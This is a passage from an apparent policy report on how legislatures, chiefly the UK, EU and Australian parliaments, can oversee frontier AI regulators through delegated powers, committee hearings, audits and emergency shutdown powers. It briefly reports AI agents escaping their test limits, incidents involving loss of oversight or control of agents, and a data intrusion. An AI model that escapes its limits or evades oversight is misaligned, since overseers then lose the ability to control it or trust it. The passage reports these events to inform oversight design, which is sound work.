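An eightfold increase does not make every rule out of date. A duty to report serious incidents within 24 hours will probably make as much sense after three doublings as before, while a list of required tests may be out of date after one. Parliament can therefore put the duties likely to last in the act and leave the rest to rules that can be changed faster, provided it knows who will control them.

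### Ways to keep rules current

A legislature can let rules change without a new act by imposing a broad duty, such as managing serious risks, and leaving the detail to codes like Ofcom's. It can also allow delegated legislation, which in Britain usually means regulations made by a minister. Both Houses must approve regulations under the affirmative procedure, while those under the negative procedure become law unless either House annuls them, normally within 40 days. An act can also let an agency change a number, such as the computing threshold that determines which models the rules cover, or let a minister make emergency orders.

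| Method | Who approves a change | When Parliament learns of it | What Parliament can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New act | Both Houses | Before it becomes law | Anything, and members can amend the text |
| Code under a broad duty | The regulator, often with the minister's consent | When the minister lays the draft | The whole code, if the act lets a House reject it |
| Affirmative regulations | The minister and both Houses | Before they take effect | The whole set of regulations |
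| Negative regulations | The minister | Usually three weeks before they take effect | The whole set, within the time limit |
| Agency threshold | The agency | When the agency publishes it | Nothing, unless the act gives it a veto |
| Emergency order | The minister | Usually after it takes effect | The order, but not what it has already caused |

The Commons last used its veto over negative regulations in 1979, so the veto is a weaker check than it appears. Members can't amend regulations under either the negative or the affirmative procedure, so they tend to accept a flawed rule rather than have no rule.

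Australia gives its parliament more control over agencies. Under the Legislation Act 2003, either house can disallow most binding agency rules if a member gives notice within 15 sitting days after a rule is tabled in that house. Governments usually lack a Senate majority, so they can't count on defeating a disallowance motion there. Members examining the bill for the AI regulator should check that it doesn't exempt the regulator's standards from disallowance.

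The best argument for delegated powers is that Britain's cyber security rules fell out of date without them. Ministers could update the 2018 rules under the European Communities Act 1972, but they lost that power when Parliament repealed the act as Britain left the European Union. In a memorandum on the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, officials admit that the rules became outdated while attacks grew more frequent and sophisticated. Companies that run other organisations' IT systems stayed largely outside the rules, even after criminals broke into one in 2024 and exposed the payroll records of 27,000 military personnel, reservists and veterans. Ministers needed a new act to regulate these companies.

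The Bill lets ministers update the rules by regulation, within limits. To extend the rules to a new type of activity, they must show that it is essential to the economy or to the daily functioning of society, and both Houses must approve. They can raise the maximum fine for a business, but never above £17 million or 10% of annual turnover, whichever is higher. A frontier AI act could reasonably copy this approach, in which Parliament sets the limits and ministers change the rules within them.

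The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* (House of Lords, September 2026) examines a power that lets the Home Secretary change how the immigration rules apply without even informing Parliament. An AI regulator could do something similar by deciding not to enforce a rule it thought obsolete. That may be sensible for a few weeks, but the act should make the regulator publish every such waiver and send it to Parliament.

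### The European Commission's power over thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the top class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 51 lets the Commission amend that figure as technology develops.

The Commission consults experts chosen by the national governments, then adopts the change and notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where those governments vote. Either body can block the change within three months and can extend that period by another three, but neither can amend it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members (361 of 720) to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. If neither objects, the change takes effect.

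They can also withdraw the power itself at any time, although changes already in force would remain valid. The power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes renewal. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before each period ends.

If better training methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in 2026. It would then fall outside the presumption while being just as dangerous. The Commission could lower the threshold to that figure to keep the same ability covered. Members of the European Parliament would then need to ask whether training had in fact become four times as efficient.

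If the Commission instead raised the threshold to 10²⁶, it would free many developers from the presumption. It might do so because it had evidence that models of that size had proved harmless, or because it wanted to help European companies. The procedure is the same in both cases, so members have to find out for themselves whether the amendment is a technical update or a change in how much risk the public bears.

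The objection period lasts three to six months. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in that time. In urgent cases, the Commission can act faster by designating a single model below the threshold as belonging to the top class. Parliament and the Council cannot veto a designation, but the developer can contest it. This division is sensible because legislators can take three months to examine a general rule, but a dangerous model may need a faster response.

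The veto's main weakness is that a technical change takes effect unless legislators object. Someone in the European Parliament has to notice the change, understand it and assemble 361 votes to block it, and Parliament seldom objects to changes of this kind. But legislators can act before the new rule applies, which is better than annulling a rule that companies have already started to follow.

### The objection to bare acts

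A skeleton bill leaves nearly everything to later regulations. Two House of Lords committees criticised such bills on 24 November 2021, in the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee's *Democracy Denied* (2021) and a companion report, *Government by Diktat*. According to UK Parliament's notice of the reports, the committees complained that governments of all parties increasingly use skeleton bills to give ministers sweeping powers, and that the regulations then pass with little or no consideration. A speaker in the House of Lords' *Legislation* (2022) debate said that what should be exceptional had become "business as usual".

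Members can amend a skeleton bill, but only before they know what the rules will be, because the rules come later in regulations that members can't amend. This makes the objection stronger than a general dislike of ministers having power.

The government's AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is a recent example. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that ministers tabled it on 19 October 2026, with regulations and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that it came at the last substantive stage for amendments, a week before the debate. She thought it would let the government inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from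 a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The regulations will presumably settle the power's scope.

MPs discussed the Bill again in late November. According to Miller, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the minister for an example of what the clause would capture, and he said he might have to write to her. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, and a minister may forget an example under pressure. But members should hesitate to grant a power before the minister has explained in writing how he would use it.

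Ministers reply that such powers have limits. In the House of Commons' *Clause 29* debate in February 2026, the minister said that the Bill's main regulation-making power was "not a carte blanche" and was more proportionate than always relying on a new act. That argument is fair for technical detail, but it is a poor reason for an AI act to omit which developers it covers, the maximum penalties or the right to appeal, since Parliament can debate all of these now.

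Speed can also help a government that wants weaker rules. A Henry VIII power lets ministers change an act by regulation. In a Lords debate on 4 June (House of Lords, 2026), Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, was willing to use such powers to make AI safer. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, warned that the government's planned regulating for growth Bill could let ministers use them to set aside existing law permanently after successful trials. An AI act could address both concerns by letting ministers tighten a safeguard quickly but requiring both Houses to approve before they loosen one.

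### Expiry dates and fixed reviews

Supporters of broad powers often propose an expiry date as the remedy. Britain recently tested one in the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Act 2023, which let ministers revoke or replace laws inherited from the EU until 23 June 2026. *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers* (Eccles and Chen) reports that ministers had used the power only 29 times at the last count, and that many later reforms will need a new act.

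Ministers lost the power on the expiry date, as Parliament intended. But of 6,925 inherited laws, the government still lists 4,351 as unchanged, and some of these will now be harder to update. For frontier AI, the loss could be more serious. If the power to change a threshold lapsed, developers would remain under an outdated threshold, as happened with the cyber rules. Parliament should therefore make the power expire unless both Houses vote to renew it, and hold the vote early enough to pass a replacement if renewal fails.

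Fixed reviews have a mixed record. The Coronavirus Act 2020 required the Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. MPs renewed them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021. They could only keep or reject the powers as a whole, and few wanted to reject them all during a pandemic. The reviews still had some effect, because ministers gave up several powers before the second vote rather than defend them.

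An AI act should let members vote on each power separately. It should tie reviews to both the calendar and the technology. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every five months, it will grow about 28-fold in the two years between scheduled reviews, so the act might require an extra review whenever the regulator finds that this length has quadrupled.

Members also need to control what a review covers. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill requires the minister to report on how the legislation is working, but another clause lets the minister change by regulation what the report must cover. A minister could use this power to add a new danger or to drop an embarrassing question.

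### Emergency orders and later approval

Some decisions can't wait even for the quickest regulations. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the cyber bill proposed that regulations could give the minister "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an emergency. Parliament could examine those regulations beforehand, but the minister would decide on each shutdown.

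The usual safeguard is for the legislature to approve rules after they take effect, but approval can come late, as it did during Covid-19. England's first lockdown rules took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons first debated them on 4 May, after ministers had already amended them. Members could still have ended the rules, but they could not have undone the effects of the previous six weeks.

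The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is stricter. A minister must lay emergency regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. The Houses can also amend them, which they can't do with ordinary regulations. Even approved regulations end after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones. The government didn't use this act during the pandemic, perhaps partly because its requirements were so demanding.

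Seeking Parliament's approval after an order takes effect works better for orders that stop an AI model than for orders that permit one. If Parliament rejects a shutdown after a week, the developer can restart the model. The shutdown may have been expensive, particularly for a hospital that relied on the model, but the damage is limited. If a minister allows a developer to publish a model's weights and Parliament objects a week later, thousands of people may already have copies. An emergency power should therefore let ministers impose restrictions but never lift them.

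### The British bill that did not arrive

A government also makes a decision when it leaves the law unchanged, though it seldom publishes that decision. In March 2023 the Conservative government expected to require regulators to have due regard to its AI principles. That December, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons science committee, asked Donelan what would be wrong with a one-clause bill imposing this duty. She replied that a bill on that alone would be peculiar, that every country would legislate eventually, and that it was better to understand the risks first.

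Donelan's caution made sense for detailed rules about a technology that nobody understood well. It was a weaker reason to delay requiring regulators to consider the government's principles, which they can do without knowing what the next model will do. Clark also asked for a formal published analysis of gaps in regulators' powers. Donelan thought it might be out of date within months, but a list published in 2023 would have let Parliament see which gaps ministers knew about then and check later what they had done about them.

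Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but named no bill and gave no date, so Parliament could hold ministers to little more than that aim.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, made the promise much more precise. He said the government would legislate within the next year to make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and to turn the institute into an arm's-length body. This gave Parliament a deadline and two results to check, and by late 2025 ministers had delivered neither result. Members were entitled to ask whether ministers had changed their minds, run out of parliamentary time or deferred to the United States, because each answer would call for a different response.

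The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. In the Lords debate the next month, Lord Clement-Jones said a manifesto commitment had been "abandoned without explanation". Lord Harper, a Conservative who opposes a single AI regulator, asked the minister to explain. Baroness Lloyd replied that most AI should be regulated where people use it, because AI is a general-purpose technology and existing regulators understand their sectors.

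That is a reason for the new policy, but it doesn't explain why ministers changed their position, because AI was just as general in 2024 and regulators knew their sectors then too. Ministers may since have learned something that made a frontier bill less useful, and if so, the Lords were entitled to hear it.

Lord Tarassenko drafted his own bill to give the AI Security Institute a statutory basis, but it did not win a place in the ballot for peers' bills. He feared that a future government could close the institute overnight. A statute would prevent that, but it would not guarantee the institute access to new models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing new American models. A British act could make access a condition of selling a model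 in Britain, but it could not oblige the US government to let the developer comply.

By October 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents and a change of prime minister, Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, replied in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. The cyber amendment a week later partly met her criticism, but "necessary" is too vague for Parliament to test. Members could ask Narayan what sort of incident or test result would make a frontier bill necessary, and return to his answer when one occurs. He might find the question hard to answer, since *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on which risks the rules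 should address.

On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concluded that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It identified ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment. The Society for Computers & Law's summary, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, adds that the MPs want a bill in the next session and a statutory regulator separate from the institute. The government normally replies within two months, so by mid-January 2027 ministers should have to accept that timetable or explain why they reject it.

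When Burnham gives evidence to the Liaison Committee at the end of November, members can also ask him why Parliament should wait for other countries to agree before imposing new duties on frontier developers. 10 Downing Street reports that he wants international agreement that developers should report incidents quickly and that independent experts should be able to check how they manage risks. He hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. International rules would have advantages over a British act because most frontier developers are abroad, but British law does not yet impose these duties on frontier developers generally.

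## What legislatures can do, and what they answer for themselves

Legislators have several ways to find out why a minister left a power unused or whether a regulator does its job well. Each provides a different kind of information, and most need someone in the legislature with the time to use them.

### The tools and what each reveals

A written question to a minister works best when the member asks for a fact. In February 2026 a member of parliament asked the British technology department how adequate current risk modelling for frontier AI was. Narayan, the minister, replied 13 days later by describing the AI Security Institute's role, and did not answer the question. In April he gave a similarly general reply to a question about the merits of requiring independent safety assessments. Questions about whether something is "adequate" or what its "merits" are can easily be answered in general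 terms. He would have found that harder if a member had asked how many models the Institute tested before release last year, and how often a developer withheld the version without safeguards.

Legislators who question a minister in person can follow up on the answer. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in June that the Institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release. A peer could then ask what the testers found and whether the company changed anything.

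Committees can also write letters, which suit technical subjects because the recipient has time to consult experts. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July, the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September to ask for an update (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The Treasury Committee had written to the National Cyber Security Centre about frontier models on 25 June (*Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre*, 2026). The Centre replied within three weeks, but the committee took nearly seven more weeks, until 2 September, to publish the reply (*Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair*, 2026).

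In a hearing, members can press the person who made the decision, unless the witness is a civil servant who must speak for the minister under the Osmotherly Rules. They can also compare the answers of several witnesses and notice which questions make the witnesses uncomfortable. Confident speakers do well in hearings, though, so a committee should ask for the figures in writing beforehand.

Budget hearings show whether a regulator can afford its duties. The British version is weak because the Commons can cut or reject a department's spending plans but cannot increase them, and it has not defeated one for about a century. In Australia, Senate committees question ministers, officials and the heads of regulators at estimates hearings several times a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. These hearings nominally concern spending but cover almost everything an agency does. A senator could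 ask the AI regulator at each round how many testing posts were vacant, and would soon see a trend.

At a pre-appointment hearing, a committee questions the minister's candidate to head a regulator before the candidate starts work. It is the best chance to find out whether the candidate understands the subject and would stand up to a minister. In 2022 the Commons culture committee approved Lord Grade as chair of Ofcom but complained that he lacked depth on social media and online safety, which Ofcom was about to regulate. A committee can also use the hearing to set expectations. In 2026 MPs endorsed the next chair of the Office for Environmental Protection but insisted that she improve relations with farmers, according to the news list below the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*. These hearings are only advisory in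 Britain, and in 2016 the education secretary appointed Amanda Spielman as chief inspector of schools even though the Education Committee had refused to support her.

Auditors can spend months on one regulator and read documents that legislators never see. The National Audit Office examined Ofcom's preparations for online safety in July 2023, three months before the Online Safety Act became law. An AI regulator would benefit from an audit this early, while it could still change its recruitment plan cheaply. But the law bars the Office from questioning the merits of policy, so it could find that the regulator had hired too few testers but not that ministers had accepted too much risk.

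Statutory reports contain what the act requires and whatever else the regulator chooses to disclose. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* reports that in 2024 the Commons science committee asked Britain's AI institute to disclose which models it had tested before release, summarise the results, and say whether it had requested changes. An act could require these three items every year, so that the committee would not need to ask and any gap in the series would be obvious.

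The last tool is the vote to reject delegated legislation. Such votes rarely succeed in Britain, but the threat of one can prompt an explanation. In the Australian Senate, the committee that examines delegated legislation often lodges a notice to disallow a rule while it waits for the minister's answers, and withdraws the notice once the minister has explained the rule or promised to change it. Members could use this method to find out why an AI regulator chose a particular computing threshold.

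### Inspection and complaint

In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz challenged the common view that the US Congress neglected its duty to oversee agencies. In what they called "police patrol" oversight, legislators regularly inspect a sample of an agency's work to look for problems. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions and complain, and they act when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had mostly chosen fire alarm oversight and that this was a sensible choice.

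Legislators have good reasons to rely on complaints more than inspections. Inspectors spend much of their time on decisions that nobody objects to, and a small sample will miss most violations. People harmed by a bad decision have a strong reason to report it, and they do the work of finding it. If a tax agency wrongly rejects 10,000 claims and only one victim in a hundred complains, legislators still receive 100 letters. They also get credit for helping the people who write.

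Complaints alert a legislature only if the harm happens often enough, and visibly enough, for somebody to complain in time. Suppose a regulator clears 20 frontier models a year, and its tests are so poor that one clearance in 100 leads to a disaster, when good tests would reduce that to one in 1,000. Over a five-year parliament it clears 100 models. The chance that none leads to a disaster is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%, with the poor tests, and about 90% with the good ones. So a legislature that waited for complaints would have more than one chance in three of hearing none during that parliament, even though each clearance was ten times as likely to lead to a disaster as it should have been.

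Inspection would find the problem much sooner, because the poor practice behind a rare disaster may itself be common. An inspector could then find it without waiting for a disaster or predicting which model will cause one. Suppose that in half of the 100 cases, the testers never received the version of the model without safeguards. An inspector who reads ten of the files at random has less than one chance in 1,000 of picking none of those cases.

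Complaints about an AI regulator would also come mostly from developers. A developer whose model is held back knows at once that the regulator is responsible and can afford lobbyists. The people who would be harmed if the regulator wrongly cleared the model do not know this in advance. A legislature that relied on complaints would therefore hear mainly that the regulator was too strict, and might press it to relax tests that were already too weak.

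Some harms stay hidden after they occur. Nobody in the Australian government could complain about the Medicare intrusion of June 2026 until OpenAI disclosed it in September. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the parliamentary committee cited this delay as evidence that Australia needed stronger data safeguards.

Legislators can get better warning of dangers by protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports, since a developer's staff often know about a danger long before outsiders do. These measures help with hidden harms, but a disaster that has not yet happened produces no complaints, so a legislature also needs some routine inspection for frontier AI.

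### How often committees inspect regulators

The best evidence on British practice comes from the Institute for Government's *Parliament and regulators*. Gill, Bishop and Parris (2024) identified 116 statutory regulators accountable to the UK Parliament. They went through transcripts of select committee hearings from December 2019 to March 2024 to see which regulators had appeared and why. They also interviewed committee members, parliamentary staff, civil servants and regulators.

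Only 35 of the 116 regulators had attended a general session on their work. Another 46 had appeared only in some other capacity, usually as witnesses in an inquiry into a particular subject, and 35 had not appeared at all. So for 81 regulators, or 70%, no committee had held a hearing on basic matters such as whether the regulator had the right objectives, how it balanced them and how it planned for future risks. More than half of the one-off sessions on specific issues followed a crisis or a topical event.

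A quarter of the regulators accounted for over 70% of the sessions. The Financial Conduct Authority gave evidence 36 times and Ofgem, the energy regulator, 24 times, but the Food Standards Agency appeared only three times and the Office for Nuclear Regulation only twice. McCubbins and Schwartz's theory would predict much of this pattern. Millions of people notice a higher energy bill and write to their member of parliament, but nobody writes in about a nuclear regulator that is slowly getting worse. In this respect, a frontier AI regulator would be more like the nuclear regulator than the energy regulator.

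The figures count hearings and do not measure the quality of scrutiny. A committee can also learn a lot from letters and private briefings, and the period included the pandemic, which dominated politics for two years. Some of the 35 absent regulators are small professional bodies that Parliament can reasonably leave to others. But Gill and colleagues found no sign that committees had chosen their priorities by systematically comparing the regulators' powers and the risks they oversee. Some committees did not know which regulators they were responsible for.

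Committees are mainly short of members' time. Commons committees usually meet once or twice a week and have five or six permanent staff, while some European Parliament committees have up to 30 staff. In the year to November 2025, the Business and Trade Committee, one of the busiest, held 34 evidence sessions, including seven emergency hearings, and published 11 reports. If a committee with that workload had a dozen regulators to oversee and held one session a year with each, it would spend over a third of its sessions on them.

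Gill and colleagues therefore propose modest reforms. The relevant Commons committee would hold a general session with each regulator at least once per parliament, or explain why it had not. Parliament would also set up a small unit of specialists to support committees in both Houses. The regulator for frontier AI should have a general session every year, because the models could change greatly over the course of a parliament.

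New Zealand already does something like this. Its parliament assigns the yearly performance review of each department and Crown entity to a select committee. The committee may do little more than read the annual report, but it must at least decide that this is enough.

In February 2024 the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee published *Who watches the watchdogs?*, its report on the performance, independence and accountability of British regulators. The committee found that Parliament's scrutiny was too patchy, and proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance, an independent body that would investigate regulators and report to Parliament, much as the National Audit Office does on spending. The government of the day declined to create it.

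Gill and colleagues would also rather expand the National Audit Office's work than add a new body, and for frontier AI they are probably right. An office covering more than a hundred regulators would have few people who could read a model evaluation, whereas auditors could borrow such people for a single study. But the proposal addressed a real gap, because the National Audit Office has limits and members cannot do the inspections themselves. The government left that gap open when it rejected the new office without giving the auditors a wider remit.

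### Scrutiny of frontier AI in 2025 and 2026

Committees have given frontier AI much more attention than Parliament gave the nuclear regulator, and some have moved quickly. Australia's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence sent early advice to the Prime Minister by letter on 12 October 2026, before finishing its report and less than eight weeks after the two houses appointed it. The government announced its plan for a regulator four weeks later. Xinhua reports that in the letter the committee called for embedded evaluators and a continuing parliamentary inquiry that could rapidly review new regulation. At a hearing earlier in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had apologised for the Medicare incident and said the company would support mandatory reporting.

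*AI Select Committee*, published on The Point, a think tank's opinion site, asked in a headline whether the hearings were scrutiny or "a corporate sales pitch". That is a fair question for any committee that relies on companies to describe their own conduct. The committee's best answer is its proposal for evaluators with inside access, whose findings later committees could compare with the companies' testimony.

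The final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, had been published by 24 November, when Dynamic Business covered it in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report's most important recommendation for parliament is a standing committee on AI. A select committee ceases to exist when its task is done, so without a standing committee nobody would have the job of asking in 2028 what became of the report's 46 recommendations. A standing committee could also keep staff who understood the subject.

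In early 2025 the Australian parliament's audit committee reported on how public bodies use AI (Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*, 2025). The Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations* includes a statutory joint committee on AI and emerging technologies to provide "effective and continuous" oversight. The audit committee addressed this recommendation to the government, but the two houses can set up a joint committee by passing resolutions. If there is still no such committee when the AI regulator opens, parliament will bear much of the responsibility.

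In Britain, the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a session on 8 July at which members asked three ministers 43 questions. When the government reorganised its departments, the committee also took on science and innovation and became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes a longer inquiry that it opened on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described the safety concerns that had led them to leave. Members put this testimony to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then heard from the AI Security Institute and senior officials.

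The order of the hearings worked well because the companies had to respond to people who knew their laboratories, and the officials could not claim to have been unaware of the dispute. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, said officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. The Society for Computers and Law adds that the hearings showed that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them, and that contracts and financial penalties can discourage staff from speaking.

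The committee agreed its report four weeks after that hearing. The report identified the ten gaps in British safeguards and said who should fill them. Decisions about what risks society should accept must rest "with Government, accountable to Parliament" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee). The AI Security Institute would supply evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the requirements. The committee has also promised to keep its inquiry open, track commitments and return to questions that witnesses left unanswered, which is closer to continuous oversight than most committees manage.

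Too many British committees may be watching one small institute. The business, science, Treasury and human rights committees have all asked about frontier AI, and the Cabinet Office, where Narayan holds half of his post, answers to another. Each committee can leave the dull work of yearly inspection to the others. When an act creates a regulator, the Commons should name one committee responsible for it, and the others could still join its hearings.

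A prime minister can tell members how seriously the government takes a subject, which no regulator can. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that when the Prime Minister appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November, he read out parts of the Institute's letter, including its view that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He also admitted that he had needed persuading to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet.

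The European Parliament set up a working group from its internal market and civil liberties committees to monitor how the Commission applies the AI Act. The group has the advantages of a continuing task and members who helped to write the law, but it does much of its work in private. In March 2025 several of the Act's negotiators publicly objected that a draft code of practice for general-purpose models would make some risk assessments voluntary. They could object before the code was final because they were following the drafting. The Act also requires the Commission to evaluate by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The evaluation, like the power to object to new thresholds, helps only if members read what they receive.

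Hearings in the US Congress have mostly been about companies, because there is no federal frontier AI regulator to summon. In May 2025, Sam Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee what he thought America needed to compete with China. That September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from parents who blamed chatbots for harm to their children, including two deaths. The second hearing shows complaint-based oversight working well, because the parents knew which product their children had used and could describe what it had written. Nobody could give similar testimony about a model that a laboratory had tested badly and had not yet released.

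### Secret material

A committee may be unable to discuss the most important facts about a frontier model in public, such as how to defeat its safeguards or which foreign state has tried to steal it. British select committees can demand papers from a regulator, which may ask to supply them in confidence. Members then learn more, but they cannot use what they learn to embarrass anyone. If a regulator tells members in a closed session that it cleared a model despite serious doubts, they cannot ask an outside expert whether this was reasonable, and voters will never know that they questioned the regulator about it.

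American intelligence oversight shows how empty such a briefing can be. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret surveillance programme. He then sent the Vice President a handwritten letter and kept a sealed copy. He wrote that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff, so he felt unable to evaluate the programme, much less endorse it. The administration could still say later that it had informed Congress.

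A committee that examines AI in private needs its own cleared technical staff and enough time to study the papers. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, has cleared staff and sees secret documents. But the Prime Minister nominates its members and can keep material out of its reports. The committee sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, and the public could not read it until July 2020, after a general election. A similar committee for AI should choose its own subjects and publish a version of each report by a fixed date, marking any removals.

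Members should also ask whose interests secrecy would protect. National security may justify a closed session, but a developer's wish to avoid bad publicity does not. Trade secrets fall in between, and a committee can usually protect them by publishing a finding without the details behind it. For example, it could report that a company's model failed a safety test on helping with cyberattacks without publishing the test.

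### What legislatures answer for

Legislators, like ministers, answer for the powers they hold, including those they leave unused. They write or approve the regulator's mandate, vote on its budget and decide how often to inspect it. When any of these goes wrong, they cannot fairly blame the whole failure on the minister or the agency.

If Parliament tells an AI regulator to prevent "unacceptable" risks without naming any harm or requiring a minister to set the acceptable level of risk, the regulator will have to set that level itself. Members who later dislike the level should remember that they declined to set it. The business committee's list of ten gaps begins with these missing definitions. Members need not write a number into the act, but they should at least say which harms matter and who must set the level.

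Conflicting objectives are harder to notice, because each sounds reasonable. An act might require the regulator both to protect the public and to support innovation. If holding back a model serves one aim and hurts the other, the regulator will fall short on one of them whatever it decides, and members can criticise it either way. Other regulators already face this problem. According to the same news list from the Communications and Digital Committee, the Lords regulators committee warned in May 2026 that unclear government guidance, legal restrictions and the need to balance growth with other duties might prevent regulators from supporting innovation as ministers wanted. Parliament imposed many of those duties, and it could either state which takes priority or accept that the regulator will decide.

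Legislators share the blame for underfunding to different degrees. Computer Weekly reported that when the Equality and Human Rights Commission's long budget freeze began, its £17.1 million was the minimum it needed to perform its statutory functions. The Commons could not have increased that budget, but it approved the government's spending plans every year. Congress has less excuse because it decides the amounts itself. The Associated Press reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that the American counterpart of the AI Security Institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget.

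The legislature is more fully responsible for neglected scrutiny than for anything else on the list, because no minister can stop a committee from inviting a regulator. The consequences can be serious. Gill and colleagues describe how Ofgem was slow to tighten financial rules for new energy suppliers after problems became apparent in 2018. In 2021 dozens of suppliers collapsed, and customers paid an estimated £2.7 billion. Ofgem was at fault, and nobody can show that a hearing in 2019 would have changed its mind, but a member would have needed no special expertise to ask then what it was doing about weak suppliers.

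Legislatures also answer for refusing to legislate. Ministers are mostly responsible for Britain's lack of a frontier AI bill, but parliamentarians had noticed the delay. Parallel Parliament (2026) records a speaker in the Lords complaining in January that the government had stalled on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. Backbenchers can introduce their own bills, and Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill as the latest of several on AI. Such bills rarely pass without the government's help. Members of the governing party could have demanded that help in return for their support on something else, so they answer for more than the opposition does.

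Committees also let governments respond slowly to their reports. An Australian Senate committee published its final report on AI in November 2024, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources dates the government's response to 1 April 2026, more than 16 months later. The committee had done its job by reporting, but the Senate could have repeatedly called the minister's representative to explain the delay.

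It is less clear who can hold a legislature to any of this. Voters can remove its members, but they choose between parties on issues such as taxes and hospitals, and hardly anyone will base their vote on whether a committee inspected the AI regulator. Bovens's problem of many hands is also acute, because the Commons has 650 members and each can truthfully say that one vote made no difference.

Courts in some countries can make legislators take a decision they have put off. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found that a climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions to the future, and ordered the legislature to set out how emissions would fall after 2030. A similar argument about AI would be untested. American courts require Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, but 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down laws for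 lacking one. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents them from questioning what happens in Parliament.

The remaining option is for others to publicise legislators' neglect. Gill and colleagues did this by counting hearings. The count is useful because members can't dispute it or blame it on ministers. One chamber can also criticise the other, as the Lords regulators committee in effect did. Neither researchers nor the other chamber can impose a penalty, but a committee chair elected by other members has some reason to care about a bad record.

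The regulator probably knows best what the legislature has left undone. An AI act could require it to report every year which powers, funds or definitions it lacks, and the responsible committee could commit to replying publicly within three months. Some regulators would exaggerate to get more money. But if a disaster followed, anyone could look up what the regulator had asked for, how the committee had replied and how each member had voted.

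## Whether delegation moves blame away from ministers

After a disaster, voters would blame somebody within days, while a committee might spend months establishing who had asked for what. Unlike accountability, blame does not require anyone to ask for an explanation, so voters can blame someone who had little power over the outcome and overlook someone who had a lot. Amber Rudd resigned as home secretary in 2018 over the Windrush scandal, in which officials had treated long-settled Caribbean migrants as illegal immigrants. But her predecessors had taken the main decisions, as UnHerd (2025) noted.

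If ministers can shed blame by creating an agency, they have a bad reason to create one, and voters lose a way to punish them for accepting too much risk. If ministers get the blame anyway, they have a reason to keep interfering in the agency's work.

### Hood's theory and the replies to it

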